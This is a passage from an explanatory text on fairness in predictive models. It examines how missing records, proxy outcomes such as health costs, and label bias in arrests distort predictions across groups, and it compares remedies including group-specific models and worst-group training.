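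Another large study, *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer* (Beebe-Dimmer, Yee and colleagues, 2017), found the opposite pattern among 75,999 American women past menopause. Family history was associated with 1.80 times the rate of colorectal cancer among Black women and 1.31 times among White women. Only 98 Black women developed the disease, 21 of them with a family history, so the 1.80 figure has a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.93, and the association may not differ between the two groups.

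Both studies could be right if family history is better known in some populations than in others. Most of the women in the second study were college graduates, and Beebe-Dimmer and colleagues left out anyone whose family history was missing. About 14% of the Black women and 15% of the White women reported an affected relative, a much smaller gap than in the southeastern study. At the least, the second study shows that family history is useful for some Black Americans.

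### Gaps in patients' files

The participants in the southeastern study answered a questionnaire, so a doctor's failure to ask could not have affected their answers. It can affect ordinary medical files, where the differences between groups are larger. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the files of 522,105 primary care patients aged 25 to 60 in two health systems, one based in Utah and one in New York.

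| Share of patients with a relative's cancer on file | Utah | New York |
|---|---|---|
| White | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| Black | 17.3% | 24.4% |
| English-speaking | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Spanish-speaking | 18% | 15.1% |

The same pattern appeared for family history of any kind, which was on file for 71% of White patients and 54% of Black patients in Utah. It also appeared both among patients who had had cancer and among those who had not. Some patients have no family cancer on file because no relative had it, but Chavez-Yenter and colleagues take these results as a sign that differences in cancer rates do not explain the gaps. The entries for Black patients were also less detailed: in Utah, 9.5% of them specified which relative had the cancer, compared with 17.4% for White patients.

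Both health systems use an algorithm that searches these files for patients who should see a genetic specialist. It checks fixed criteria, such as whether a parent, sibling, aunt or other close relative had breast cancer before age 45. Harris, Bather and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation*, studied 157,207 patients whose files recorded a relative's cancer. About 10% met the criteria in each system, with no significant difference between Black and White patients.

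That result is less reassuring than it looks because Harris and colleagues excluded everyone with no family cancer history on file, which was 61% of the patients in Utah and 73% in New York. They used statistical methods to fill in missing ages, sexes, languages and ethnicities, but not missing family histories. A rough estimate combining the two studies suggests that the algorithm would pick out about 4% of all White patients in Utah but only 2% of all Black patients, simply because fewer Black patients have a family history on file.

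Spanish speakers faced both problems. They were less likely than English speakers to have a relative's cancer on file, and those who did were less likely to meet the rules than similar English speakers, 17% less likely in Utah and almost 50% less likely in New York. Details matter because many of the rules depend on a relative's age at diagnosis. In Utah, patients whose files included the relationship, the type of cancer and the age were 3.5 times as likely to meet the rules as those whose files lacked the age. Only 5% of the patients had all three details on file.

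Cost and delays in care can also leave gaps in patients' medical records. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared what 134,513 volunteers in the All of Us study said about their health with their electronic health records. More than half had delayed care or struggled to afford it in the previous year. For 29 of 37 conditions, these volunteers were more likely than the rest to report a condition that was missing from their records.

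The differences between the groups were modest compared with how much was missing for everyone. Among people who reported high blood pressure, 47% of those with poor access to care had no record of it in their files, compared with 41% of the rest. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%. Some of these diagnoses may be in the files of clinics outside the study, and some people may have misremembered. But people with good access presumably misremember too, so the higher rates among people with poor access probably reflect missed care or care spread across several clinics.

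The researchers then trained a model on the files of 52,046 people to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. Its AUC did not differ significantly between people with good and poor access. But at the cutoff they used, it identified 66% of new cases among people with standard access, 58% among those who struggled with costs and 57% among those who had delayed care. When the researchers added the conditions people had reported themselves, the share identified among those who struggled with costs rose to 69%, and the gaps shrank greatly or disappeared.

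This suggests that missing information caused part of the gap, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only about 300 people developed diabetes, so the shares are much less certain than the reported margins of about half a percentage point imply. People with poor access were also younger, which by itself could put more of them below a shared cutoff. Adding self-reports did not significantly raise the AUC, so a change of cutoff may account for some of the improvement. The outcome was itself a recorded diagnosis, so the study could not count undiagnosed diabetes.

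### Why the usual methods for missing data fail

Akpinar and colleagues analyse what happens when one group's features are under-recorded and a group-blind model selects the people with the highest predicted scores. In their mathematical model, each person has a true value *z* for some feature, such as the number of doctor's visits in a year. The record shows

$$x=\begin{cases}z&\text{with probability }m_g\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

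where the recording rate *m* differs between groups. The outcome depends on the true features through a straight-line formula. To measure the harm, the researchers rank people once with a model trained on complete records and once with a model trained on incomplete ones. They then compare the share of each group that the two models select.

They prove that under-recording shrinks the weight a model gives to the affected feature and shifts some of that weight to correlated features. If the groups are otherwise alike, predictions for the group with more omissions stay closer to the average, as they do with noisy records, so that group usually has fewer people above a high cutoff.

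The opposite can happen when features offset each other. Visits to a paediatrician and visits to a specialist in adult medicine may both indicate poor health, but hardly anyone makes both, so a high value on one feature usually comes with a low value on the other. Deleting one feature removes this balance and can spread the predictions out, pushing more of the group above the cutoff. The researchers think this is uncommon in practice.

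Researchers tested the theory by deleting entries from real datasets, including Californian census records and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. They replaced the true outcomes with artificial ones that fit the straight-line formula. When they deleted education or working hours from one group's census records, the model selected fewer people from that group as high earners. When they deleted prior offences from the records of defendants who were not African American, fewer of those defendants ranked as high-risk. The total number selected was fixed, so more African American defendants took their places. Something similar could happen in practice if police catch one group's offences more often than another's.

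Three standard ways to handle missing data did not reliably solve the problem:

- An analyst can drop the feature. But when the researchers dropped working hours from the census model, it selected too many women as high earners, because women worked about five hours a week less than men on average and the model could no longer take this into account.
- *Multiple imputation* fills each gap with several plausible values. Since nobody knows which zeros are gaps, the researchers had to fill them all. Many defendants really had no prior offences, and the method gave them some. The group with the deleted entries then had too many people ranked as high-risk instead of too few.
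- Training only on people with a non-zero entry lets the model learn the true relationship. It made the disparity worse, because the model then applied that relationship to records that were still incomplete.

The worked example shows that a model can use the true relationship and still predict wrongly. With the true risks of 4% and 2%, it will predict 2% for someone in B with no affected parent on file, but the right prediction is 2.1%.

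Akpinar and colleagues propose correcting the training and the prediction separately. During training, they replace the usual error for each record with

$$\frac{1}{m_g}\times(\text{error on the record as it stands})-\frac{1-m_g}{m_g}\times(\text{error with the entry set to zero}).$$

An entry keeps its true value with probability *m* and becomes zero otherwise. The second term subtracts what the false zeros add on average, so the expected result is the error on the complete record. When making predictions, the method replaces a zero with the average true value among people in the same group whose entry is zero. In group B, 500 of the 9,500 people with a zero entry (5.3%) have an affected parent, so the corrected prediction is 2% plus 5.3% of the 2-point difference, or 2.1%.

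In the COMPAS test, this method reduced the disparity considerably without making the model less accurate. But the test favoured the method, because the outcomes followed the formula it assumes and the researchers had deleted entries at random within the group, as it requires.

The method also needs the recording rate, which is hard to learn from incomplete records. An outside source, such as claims data from private insurers, could supply it. Without one, Akpinar and colleagues train a second model to predict who has a non-zero entry from the other features and the outcome, then average its predictions over the people who have a non-zero entry. This works only if the other features and the outcome nearly determine who has the condition. In group B, the only other information is who developed the disease, so the procedure would estimate the recording rate at about 5% when it is 50%.

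### Child-welfare screening and families on public insurance

Disadvantaged people sometimes have more complete records than other people. American government agencies can often see the medical treatment of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but not of people with private insurance. If a county uses such data to look for children at risk, the data will include a poor parent's treatment for depression but not a richer parent's.

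Suppose 10% of parents in each group have had treatment for addiction, and the county later removes 4% of the treated parents' children and 2% of other parents' children. The county's records include every treatment among Medicaid families but only half of those among privately insured families. A model that flags families above a risk of 3% flags 10% of Medicaid families and 5% of privately insured families, although the two groups are equally risky. The predictions are more accurate for the poorer group. Because every flagged family has a risk of 4%, someone who checked only flagged families would find nothing wrong.

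The writer Virginia Eubanks argued that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen reports of child maltreatment, unfairly exposes poor families to scrutiny because it relies on data about families who use public services.

Akpinar and colleagues studied this problem using an American county's records of 39,365 births, 28% of them to families on Medicaid. They trained a model to predict which children would enter foster care within three years. It was similar to one that Allegheny County uses in Hello Baby, which offers voluntary help to families with newborns. They then set all mental and behavioural health entries to zero for families not on Medicaid and retrained the model.

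Without those entries, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often when it selected less than a tenth of all families. Removing them had a smaller effect on Black families, who were more often on Medicaid. The county's original records were already missing much of the privately insured families' treatment, so the comparison probably understates the problem and can't show how many Medicaid families a model with complete records would select.

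With the health features removed for everyone, the model selected fewer Medicaid families than it had with the original records, but noticeably more Black families when it selected less than about 7% of all families. Whether extra selection hurts a family depends on what selection leads to. Hello Baby offers selected families help, but in the screening of maltreatment reports, selection can lead to an investigation.

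## When the recorded outcome is wrong for one group

Records can be wrong about the outcome as well as the features, and errors in the outcome are harder to detect. Testing can expose the effect of missing family histories, because patients without one on file become ill more often than the model predicts. But if the patients' own illnesses are missing, the model learns to predict who will be diagnosed, and it will appear accurate when tested against the same diagnoses.

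Suppose a clinic wants to predict who has an illness using only whether a person has a cough. The illness is twice as common in group B as in group A, but doctors diagnose every case in A and only a random half of the cases in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a cough | 500 | 500 |
| Diagnosed | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Actually ill | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) |
| People without a cough | 500 | 500 |
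| Diagnosed | 25 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| Actually ill | 25 (5%) | 50 (10%) |

A model fitted to the diagnoses predicts a 20% risk for people with a cough and 5% for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated to the diagnoses in both groups, with an AUC of 0.67 and a mean squared error of 0.104 in each. Its error against the true cases is still 0.104 for A but 0.186 for B, where every predicted risk is half the true risk. The halved risks account for about a quarter of that difference. The rest arises because the true risks in B are closer to 50%, which makes illness harder to predict.

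If the clinic tests only people with a predicted risk above 8%, it tests nobody without a cough, although 500 people in B who have no cough have a true risk of 10%. A group-aware model would make the same mistake, because the diagnosis rates are identical in the two groups.

The model still ranks B's members correctly, because doctors miss cases at random and so halve all the risks alike. The ranking suffers when doctors miss some kinds of patients more than others. Let *r* be the true risk for people with certain features, *d* the share of ill people whom doctors diagnose, and *f* the share of healthy people whom they wrongly diagnose. Then

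$$\text{recorded rate}=d\,r+f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose the true risk in B is 20% for people with a regular doctor and 40% for people without one, and there are no false diagnoses. If doctors diagnose 80% of cases in the first group but 20% in the second, the recorded rates are 16% and 8%. The model will rank people without a regular doctor as lower risk, although their true risk is twice as high.

### How recorded outcomes go wrong

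Developers often use a *proxy*, an outcome that is easy to measure, in place of the one they care about. They may use health costs to stand for health needs, arrests for crimes, or supervisors' ratings for job performance. The record of the proxy may be accurate. For example, an insurer knows exactly what it paid for each patient. But predictions still go wrong if the proxy relates to the target differently in different groups, as when insurers spend less on one group's patients than on equally sick patients from another.

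Under-diagnosis is a different problem because the developer has chosen the right outcome but doctors have missed some of the cases, as in the example of the cough.

In other cases, the outcome is known only for people whom someone selected. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose 30% of applicants with a certain credit file would default, in both A and B. Loan officers also interview applicants but keep no record of what they learn. They approve half of A's applicants, and 20% of those approved default. They are stricter with B and approve only the most convincing quarter, of whom 10% default. A group-aware model fitted to these loans predicts a risk of 20% for A and 10% for B. B looks safer because the officers were stricter with it. If the lender then replaces the interviews with the model, the model will underestimate the 30% risk in both groups,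 and by more in B.

This distortion would not occur if the officers relied only on facts that the model also has. But if they refused everyone in B with a certain kind of file, the lender would have no outcomes for those people. Blattner and Nelson partly avoided the problem by looking at how refused mortgage applicants handled their other debts.

Hospitals have a similar problem with untested patients. An analyst who leaves them out has the same difficulty as the lender, while one who counts them as healthy mislabels every patient whose illness was missed. In 2024 Trenton Chang and colleagues compared testing rates for Black and White emergency patients at two American teaching hospitals, matching patients on age, sex, main complaint and how urgent staff judged the case to be. The rate of complete blood counts was about two percentage points higher for White patients, and the rate of blood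 cultures, which can reveal a bloodstream infection, was just under one point higher. Doctors ordered troponin tests, which check for heart damage, more often for Black patients.

Gaps of this size would often have little effect on the labels. If 10% of each group had an illness and doctors tested 92% of the ill White patients and 90% of the ill Black patients, the recorded rates would be 9.2% and 9.0%. A small gap has a larger effect when doctors rarely order the test. If they tested 6% of the ill White patients and 5% of the ill Black patients, the recorded rate would be a fifth higher for White patients. The study measured how often doctors ordered tests, not how many illnesses they missed, and matched patients may still have differed in how ill they were.

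### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known study of a proxy outcome, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study analysed the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

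The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Their diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure were more severe.

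A test against the recorded outcome would not have revealed this, because the scores were well calibrated for costs. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. The scores were misleading about health because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally sick. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers linked to poverty, such as transport and work, as well as distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

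To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This calculation measures health by the number of chronic conditions, which doctors can also under-diagnose. If doctors miss a larger share of Black patients' conditions than of White patients', the true gap is larger. The researchers also adopted the programme's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, without testing it.

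The researchers then trained three models in the same way on different outcomes and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
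| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of outcome changed the Black share of the top group far more than it changed the models' overall performance. A developer who compared only overall performance could easily have thought the three outcomes were interchangeable.

Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they did little to correct the scores. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the group 18.3% Black, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have made it 29.2% Black.

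The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, using the same features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

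It is less clear how far the rest of the industry has changed. Obermeyer discussed its progress in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) argues that American health care is adopting AI faster than it is building the oversight needed to detect unequal results, and that health systems should check tools for such problems before buying them and demand more information from vendors. This is an opinion article, so it is weak evidence about how many tools still use costs as a proxy for need.

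### When adding a feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding features can do harm when a model predicts a proxy. For example, an extra feature can improve predictions of arrests while making predictions of crime worse. Developers often include every available feature because they assume a useless one will do no harm.

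Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 300 commit an offence every year and 700 never do. Each year, police arrest a random 60% of offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 20% in the lightly policed one. The table shows residents whom police did not arrest last year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest last year | 820 | 940 |
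| Number who offend this year | 120 (14.6%) | 240 (25.5%) |
| Number whom police arrest this year | 72 (8.8%) | 48 (5.1%) |

A year without an arrest is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch more offenders. Among residents with no arrest last year, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood are therefore likely to commit fewer offences but be arrested more often. A model that predicts arrests from last year's arrests alone has an AUC of 0.72 for arrests and 0.70 for offences. Adding neighbourhood to the model raises the AUC for arrests to 0.75 but lowers the AUC for offences to 0.65. If group B lives mainly in the heavily policed neighbourhood, the model that includes neighbourhood will overrate its members' risk of offending compared with people elsewhere who have the same record.

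Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* the extra feature. Let *Ŷ* be the best prediction of the proxy from *X* and *Z* together. In a slightly rearranged form of their theorem, adding *Z* changes the mean squared error for the true outcome by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y\mid X)\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,Y\mid X)\big].$$

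The variance measures how much *Z* spreads out the predictions for people with the same *X*. The covariance measures whether that spread follows the true outcome. If the covariance is zero or negative, adding *Z* increases the error unless it leaves the predictions unchanged. If *Z* is a single feature that enters the prediction linearly, the average error rises when, among people with the same *X*, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs.

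Opposite signs are enough to make the feature harmful, but it can also make predictions worse when the signs match. If both relationships are straight lines, the formula implies that *Z* does harm when its slope for the true outcome is less than half its slope for the proxy.

The problem typically arises when the feature has little to do with the true outcome but directly affects the proxy. Where someone lives may have little effect on whether they commit a crime but a large effect on whether police arrest them for it. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more features generally holds.

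The researchers illustrated the result with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who actually reoffended, the researchers simulated new offences under different assumptions. The simpler model predicted these offences better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Which assumption is right can't be determined from the arrest records alone.

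Their health example has a more direct measure of the true outcome. They used a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study, which those researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. Two models predicted future costs. The smaller used 128 features describing current health, and the larger added past costs and demographic facts, for 150 features in all. At every programme size tested, using the smaller model to choose patients enrolled more of those who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. The comparison removed past costs and demographic facts together, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model's selections worse.

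### Approximating the true outcome

The most direct solution is to measure what the model is supposed to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. Such measures also have gaps, since a hospital has laboratory results only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

If measuring the true outcome for everyone would cost too much, a random sample may be enough to find a problem. In the cough example, the clinic could test 200 randomly chosen members of B. The model predicts that about 25 of them are ill, but the tests would find around 50, far more than chance would explain. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small to train a model can still help a developer choose between sets of features. The sample has to be random, because testing only people doctors already suspect are ill would bring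 back the selection problem. The trial loans that Blattner suggested would likewise have to go to randomly chosen low-scoring applicants.

Other data can sometimes show how far the records depart from the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after adjusting for how much people sped. Another study used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and found that concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for white people who did the same thing. Such estimates can show that arrests are a distorted measure for a group, but they don't identify the individuals who committed an offence without being caught, so they don't give developers correct labels for training.

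For many crimes, developers can't get those labels because unreported offences never reach official records. They can still simulate the missing outcomes under a range of plausible assumptions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did, and check whether the same features work best under all of them. If not, the choice of features depends on a judgement about crime and policing that more arrest data won't settle.

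The legal scholar Sandra Mayson is more sceptical about correcting the data. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she argues that when true offending rates are unknown, adjusting the records or the algorithm to match a preferred picture of offending produces predictions that reflect neither the data nor any demonstrable reality. She also rejects predicting "any arrest" just because it is easier to measure. If no data fairly represent how often people commit serious crimes, she concludes, there is no basis for predicting those crimes. She applies this to judges as well as algorithms, since a judge's sense of who is dangerous also comes from an unequal past.

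Her objection is weaker where an independent check is possible, as it is for speeding, than where arrests are the only evidence.

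## Which remedy fits which cause

A remedy can narrow an accuracy gap only if it acts on the gap's cause. For each cause, the table lists remedies that can work and common ones that usually don't.

| Cause of the gap | What can help | What usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Features predict differently in different groups | Group membership with interactions, or a separate model for each group | More records in the same proportions for one pooled model |
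| The group has too few records | More records from the group, or borrowed records from similar groups | A separate model trained on the few records available |
| The group's records are noisy or thin | Repeated or better measurements | Extra weight, separate models |
| Records leave out events or conditions | Finding the missing entries, or at least marking the gaps | Treating every blank as a "no" |
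| Available features say little about the group's outcomes | New features | Any change to the model alone |
| The recorded outcome is wrong | Measuring the true outcome, if only in a random sample | Any method trained and tested on the same faulty outcomes |

Developers should check the recorded outcome first, because every other remedy relies on it for both training and testing. In the cough example, doctors missed half of group B's cases. Even if a developer added group membership, trained separate models and collected ten times as many records, B's predicted risks would still be half the true ones.

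If the outcomes are sound, two simple tests can help narrow down the cause. A developer can train the model on larger and larger samples and check whether B's error is still falling at the largest size. If it is, more records should help. The developer can also fit a model to B alone. If that lowers B's error, the features probably predict differently in B. If B's error has leveled off and the separate model doesn't lower it, the problem is probably the features themselves.

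### Adding group membership

Adding group membership as a single feature moves the predictions for everyone in the group up or down together, which corrects a difference in intercept. Correcting a difference in slope requires an *interaction*, a term that lets a feature's effect vary between groups.

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that extra information about people can make predictions worse for some groups, though developers often assume it can only help. In the paper's artificial example, a model predicts who is ill among 101 patients.

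| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

Without age and sex, the first model cannot tell the patients apart, so it predicts that everyone is healthy. The second model has one adjustment for being young and another for being female. The first adjustment has to be large enough to mark young men as ill, and the second large enough to mark older women as ill. Young women get both adjustments, so the model marks them as ill too. Total errors fall by half, but all the remaining ones are for young women, for whom the first model was always right. A separate term for each of the four combinations of age and sex would remove every error.

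Something similar happened with real records of 1,152 people tested for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Adding age and sex to the model lowered the error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, and the error for women under 30 fell from 38.1% to 26.8%. But the error rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 (one or two more mistakes among 49 people) and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 (about three more among 123).

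Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using group membership in a model. Every group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would from a model that ignores group membership, and no group should get better predictions by claiming to be another group. They tested the usual kind of clinical model, with one term for each attribute, on six medical datasets. In four of them, the model significantly violated one of the conditions for at least one group, as measured by error rate. They used a lenient 10% threshold for significance, so a few of these results could be due to chance.

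No single technique avoided the problem in every case. On one dataset of heart patients, giving each combination of age and sex its own term in the model solved the problem for older men but created one for older women. The practical advice is therefore to train a second model that doesn't use group membership, compare the two models for every group on records held back from training, and use whichever predicts better for each group.

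They also tried this on 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury. Adding race and sex to the model lowered its overall error in predicting who would die, but raised it for Black men and for men whose race was recorded as "other". For Black women, the model was wrong more than half the time, and a model trained only on Black women cut that error by over 30 percentage points. The size of this improvement is very uncertain because the test set had only about 400 patients across six groups.

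### Separate models for each group

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, studied giving each group its own model. In their extreme example, a high value of some feature always means success in the majority and always means failure in the minority. Separate models classify everyone correctly, but a single linear model with one weight for this feature can't do better than guessing in both groups at once, even if group membership is also an input.

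Their method has three steps:

1. Split the records by group, and fit several models to each group that differ in how many people they select. For each number selected, keep the most accurate model.
2. Write down a *joint loss*, a single number that combines the errors in all groups with any penalty for treating the groups unequally, such as selecting more people from one than from another.
3. Try every combination of one model per group, and keep the one with the lowest joint loss.

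This method finds the best combination for the training data as long as more errors in a group never lower the joint loss when the number of people selected from each group stays the same. The most accurate model for each number selected is then always the right one to keep, because it also has the fewest false positives and the fewest false negatives.

Separate models need enough records from each group. When a group has few, Dwork and colleagues add the other groups' records at a reduced weight θ, between 0 and 1. Their mathematical guarantee is strongest with θ = 0, which ignores the other groups entirely, once the number of records from the group reaches

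$$n_g\ge\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

Here *M* is the number of models under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Δ is the most the groups can differ in how much better one model is than another. With 1,000 possible models, a 5% chance of failure and Δ = 0.1, borrowing stops being useful at about 2,100 records. If the groups are more alike, with Δ = 0.05, it stops being useful at about 8,500. These are cautious figures from a worst-case bound. The researchers instead chose θ in their experiments by testing different values.

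The experiments used 45 public datasets. Separate models with borrowing often had a lower error than a group-blind model, and less often a higher one. Without borrowing, a single group-aware model clearly beat separate models on a number of the datasets. Each dataset was split into "groups" by its first suitable yes-or-no feature, and some of these groups were things rather than people. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it would help disadvantaged people.

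Separate models also fail when the problem lies in the records. In Blattner and Nelson's credit study, using separate models left the gap between minority and other applicants unchanged. The number of models can also grow quickly, since every combination of five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands would require 40, many of them with hardly any data.

### Extra weight and worst-group training

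*Worst-group training* goes further than giving a small group's records extra weight. It minimises the error of whichever group has the largest:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;L_g(f),$$

where *L* is again the average error of the model *f* within a group. The developer must know people's groups during training, but the finished model can be group-blind.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that worst-group training can fail completely with a very flexible model. The researchers trained image networks to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. On new photographs, ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy overall but 41.1% in the group with the lowest accuracy, and worst-group training gave the same 41.1%. Both networks had learned virtually every training photograph, so worst-group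 training had almost no error left to reduce in any group.

The researchers then limited the networks so that they could no longer fit every photograph. Worst-group training raised accuracy in the worst-served group to 86.7%, from 37.8% with ordinary training, and lowered overall accuracy by only about two percentage points. In two other tasks with limited networks, it raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 21.3% to 84.6% for photographs of birds and from 66.0% to 77.7% for pairs of sentences.

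The method suited this task because blond hair looks much the same on men and women, so one model can serve both once it stops using sex as a shortcut. If the groups need different slopes, worst-group training only produces another compromise. In the earlier example with slopes of 2 and 0, it would give a slope of 1, the same as rebalancing the data, reducing accuracy for A and raising it for B. If B's outcomes are simply harder to predict, training may keep concentrating on B and make predictions worse for A long after the model has learned everything useful about B.

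### Predicting who will finish college

*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) tested four bias-reduction methods on data from a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models predicted which of the students who went to a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. They used 27 common features, including grades, family background and type of school. The table gives the results for a random forest before any correction. The last row follows from the other three.

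| | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who earned a degree | 72% | 73% | 56% | 63% |
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |
| All predictions that were correct | 73% | 76% | 75% | 76% |

The models that Gándara and colleagues tested are correct about equally often for every group, but their errors differ. They more often wrongly predict that Black and Hispanic students won't graduate, and that White and Asian students will. The figures therefore don't support the paper's broader conclusion that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. A college that used the predictions to award places would turn away more of the Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would overlook most of the White students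 who needed help.

The four methods worked in different ways:

- Reweighting gave more influence to successful students from the disadvantaged groups. It made almost no difference to the random forest.
- A second method altered the other features so that they revealed less about a student's race. It narrowed the gaps, most of all for Black students.
- A third built a limit on unequal treatment into the training. This was the most effective method, but gaps remained.
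- A fourth trained a second model to correct the first. It narrowed the gaps in error rates for Black and Hispanic students, but not the gap in how many students the model expected to succeed.

The researchers infer from the first result that a shortage of successful Black and Hispanic students in the data is not a main cause of the gaps. That goes a little too far, because adding new records might help even though giving existing ones extra weight did not. The fourth method also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, which is surprising because a fairness requirement normally lowers accuracy somewhat. The original model may have been poorly fitted.

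The methods could also handle only two categories, so the researchers had to combine White with Asian students and Black with Hispanic and multiracial students, although the results differed within both categories. Because graduation rates differ between groups, error rates would still differ somewhat even if a prediction of success were equally reliable in every group. None of the methods added information about why students leave college.

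### When equal accuracy only makes predictions worse

Some methods narrow the gap in error between groups by training the model to minimise the sum of its overall error and a penalty for that gap. If the penalty is too large, training can lower the sum by making predictions worse for the better-served group without benefiting anyone else, which philosophers call *levelling down*.

Dwork and colleagues show exactly when it happens for a simple penalty. Let *H* be the higher of two groups' error rates, *L* the lower, and λ the weight on equality. Then

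$$(1-\lambda)(H+L)+\lambda(H-L)=H+(1-2\lambda)L.$$

If λ is above one half, *L* has a negative coefficient, so raising the better-served group's error lowers the total. Suppose A's error rate is 10% and B's is 20%. With λ = 0.75, the total is 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Raising A's error rate to 20% lowers the total to 0.10, although B's predictions are no better. With λ = 0.25, the same change raises the total from 0.25 to 0.30. If λ is exactly one half, only the higher error counts, as in worst-group training.

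Worse predictions for A count as levelling down only if B's own error did not fall. When one model serves both groups, better predictions for B may require worse ones for A, and a developer has to weigh the gain against the loss. Levelling down is most likely when B's remaining error comes from features that carry little information about its members, because no adjustment to the model can then bring B's error down to A's.

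Equalising error rates can harm both groups. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes example, the best policy is to screen everyone with a risk above 1.5%. Among patients with diabetes, a model that includes race and ethnicity then misses 1.7% of White patients and less than 0.1% of Asian patients. To make both figures 0.7%, doctors would have to screen White patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%. More Asian patients with diabetes would go undiagnosed, and more White patients would be screened when their risk was too low to justify the test.

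### Race in predictions of reoffending

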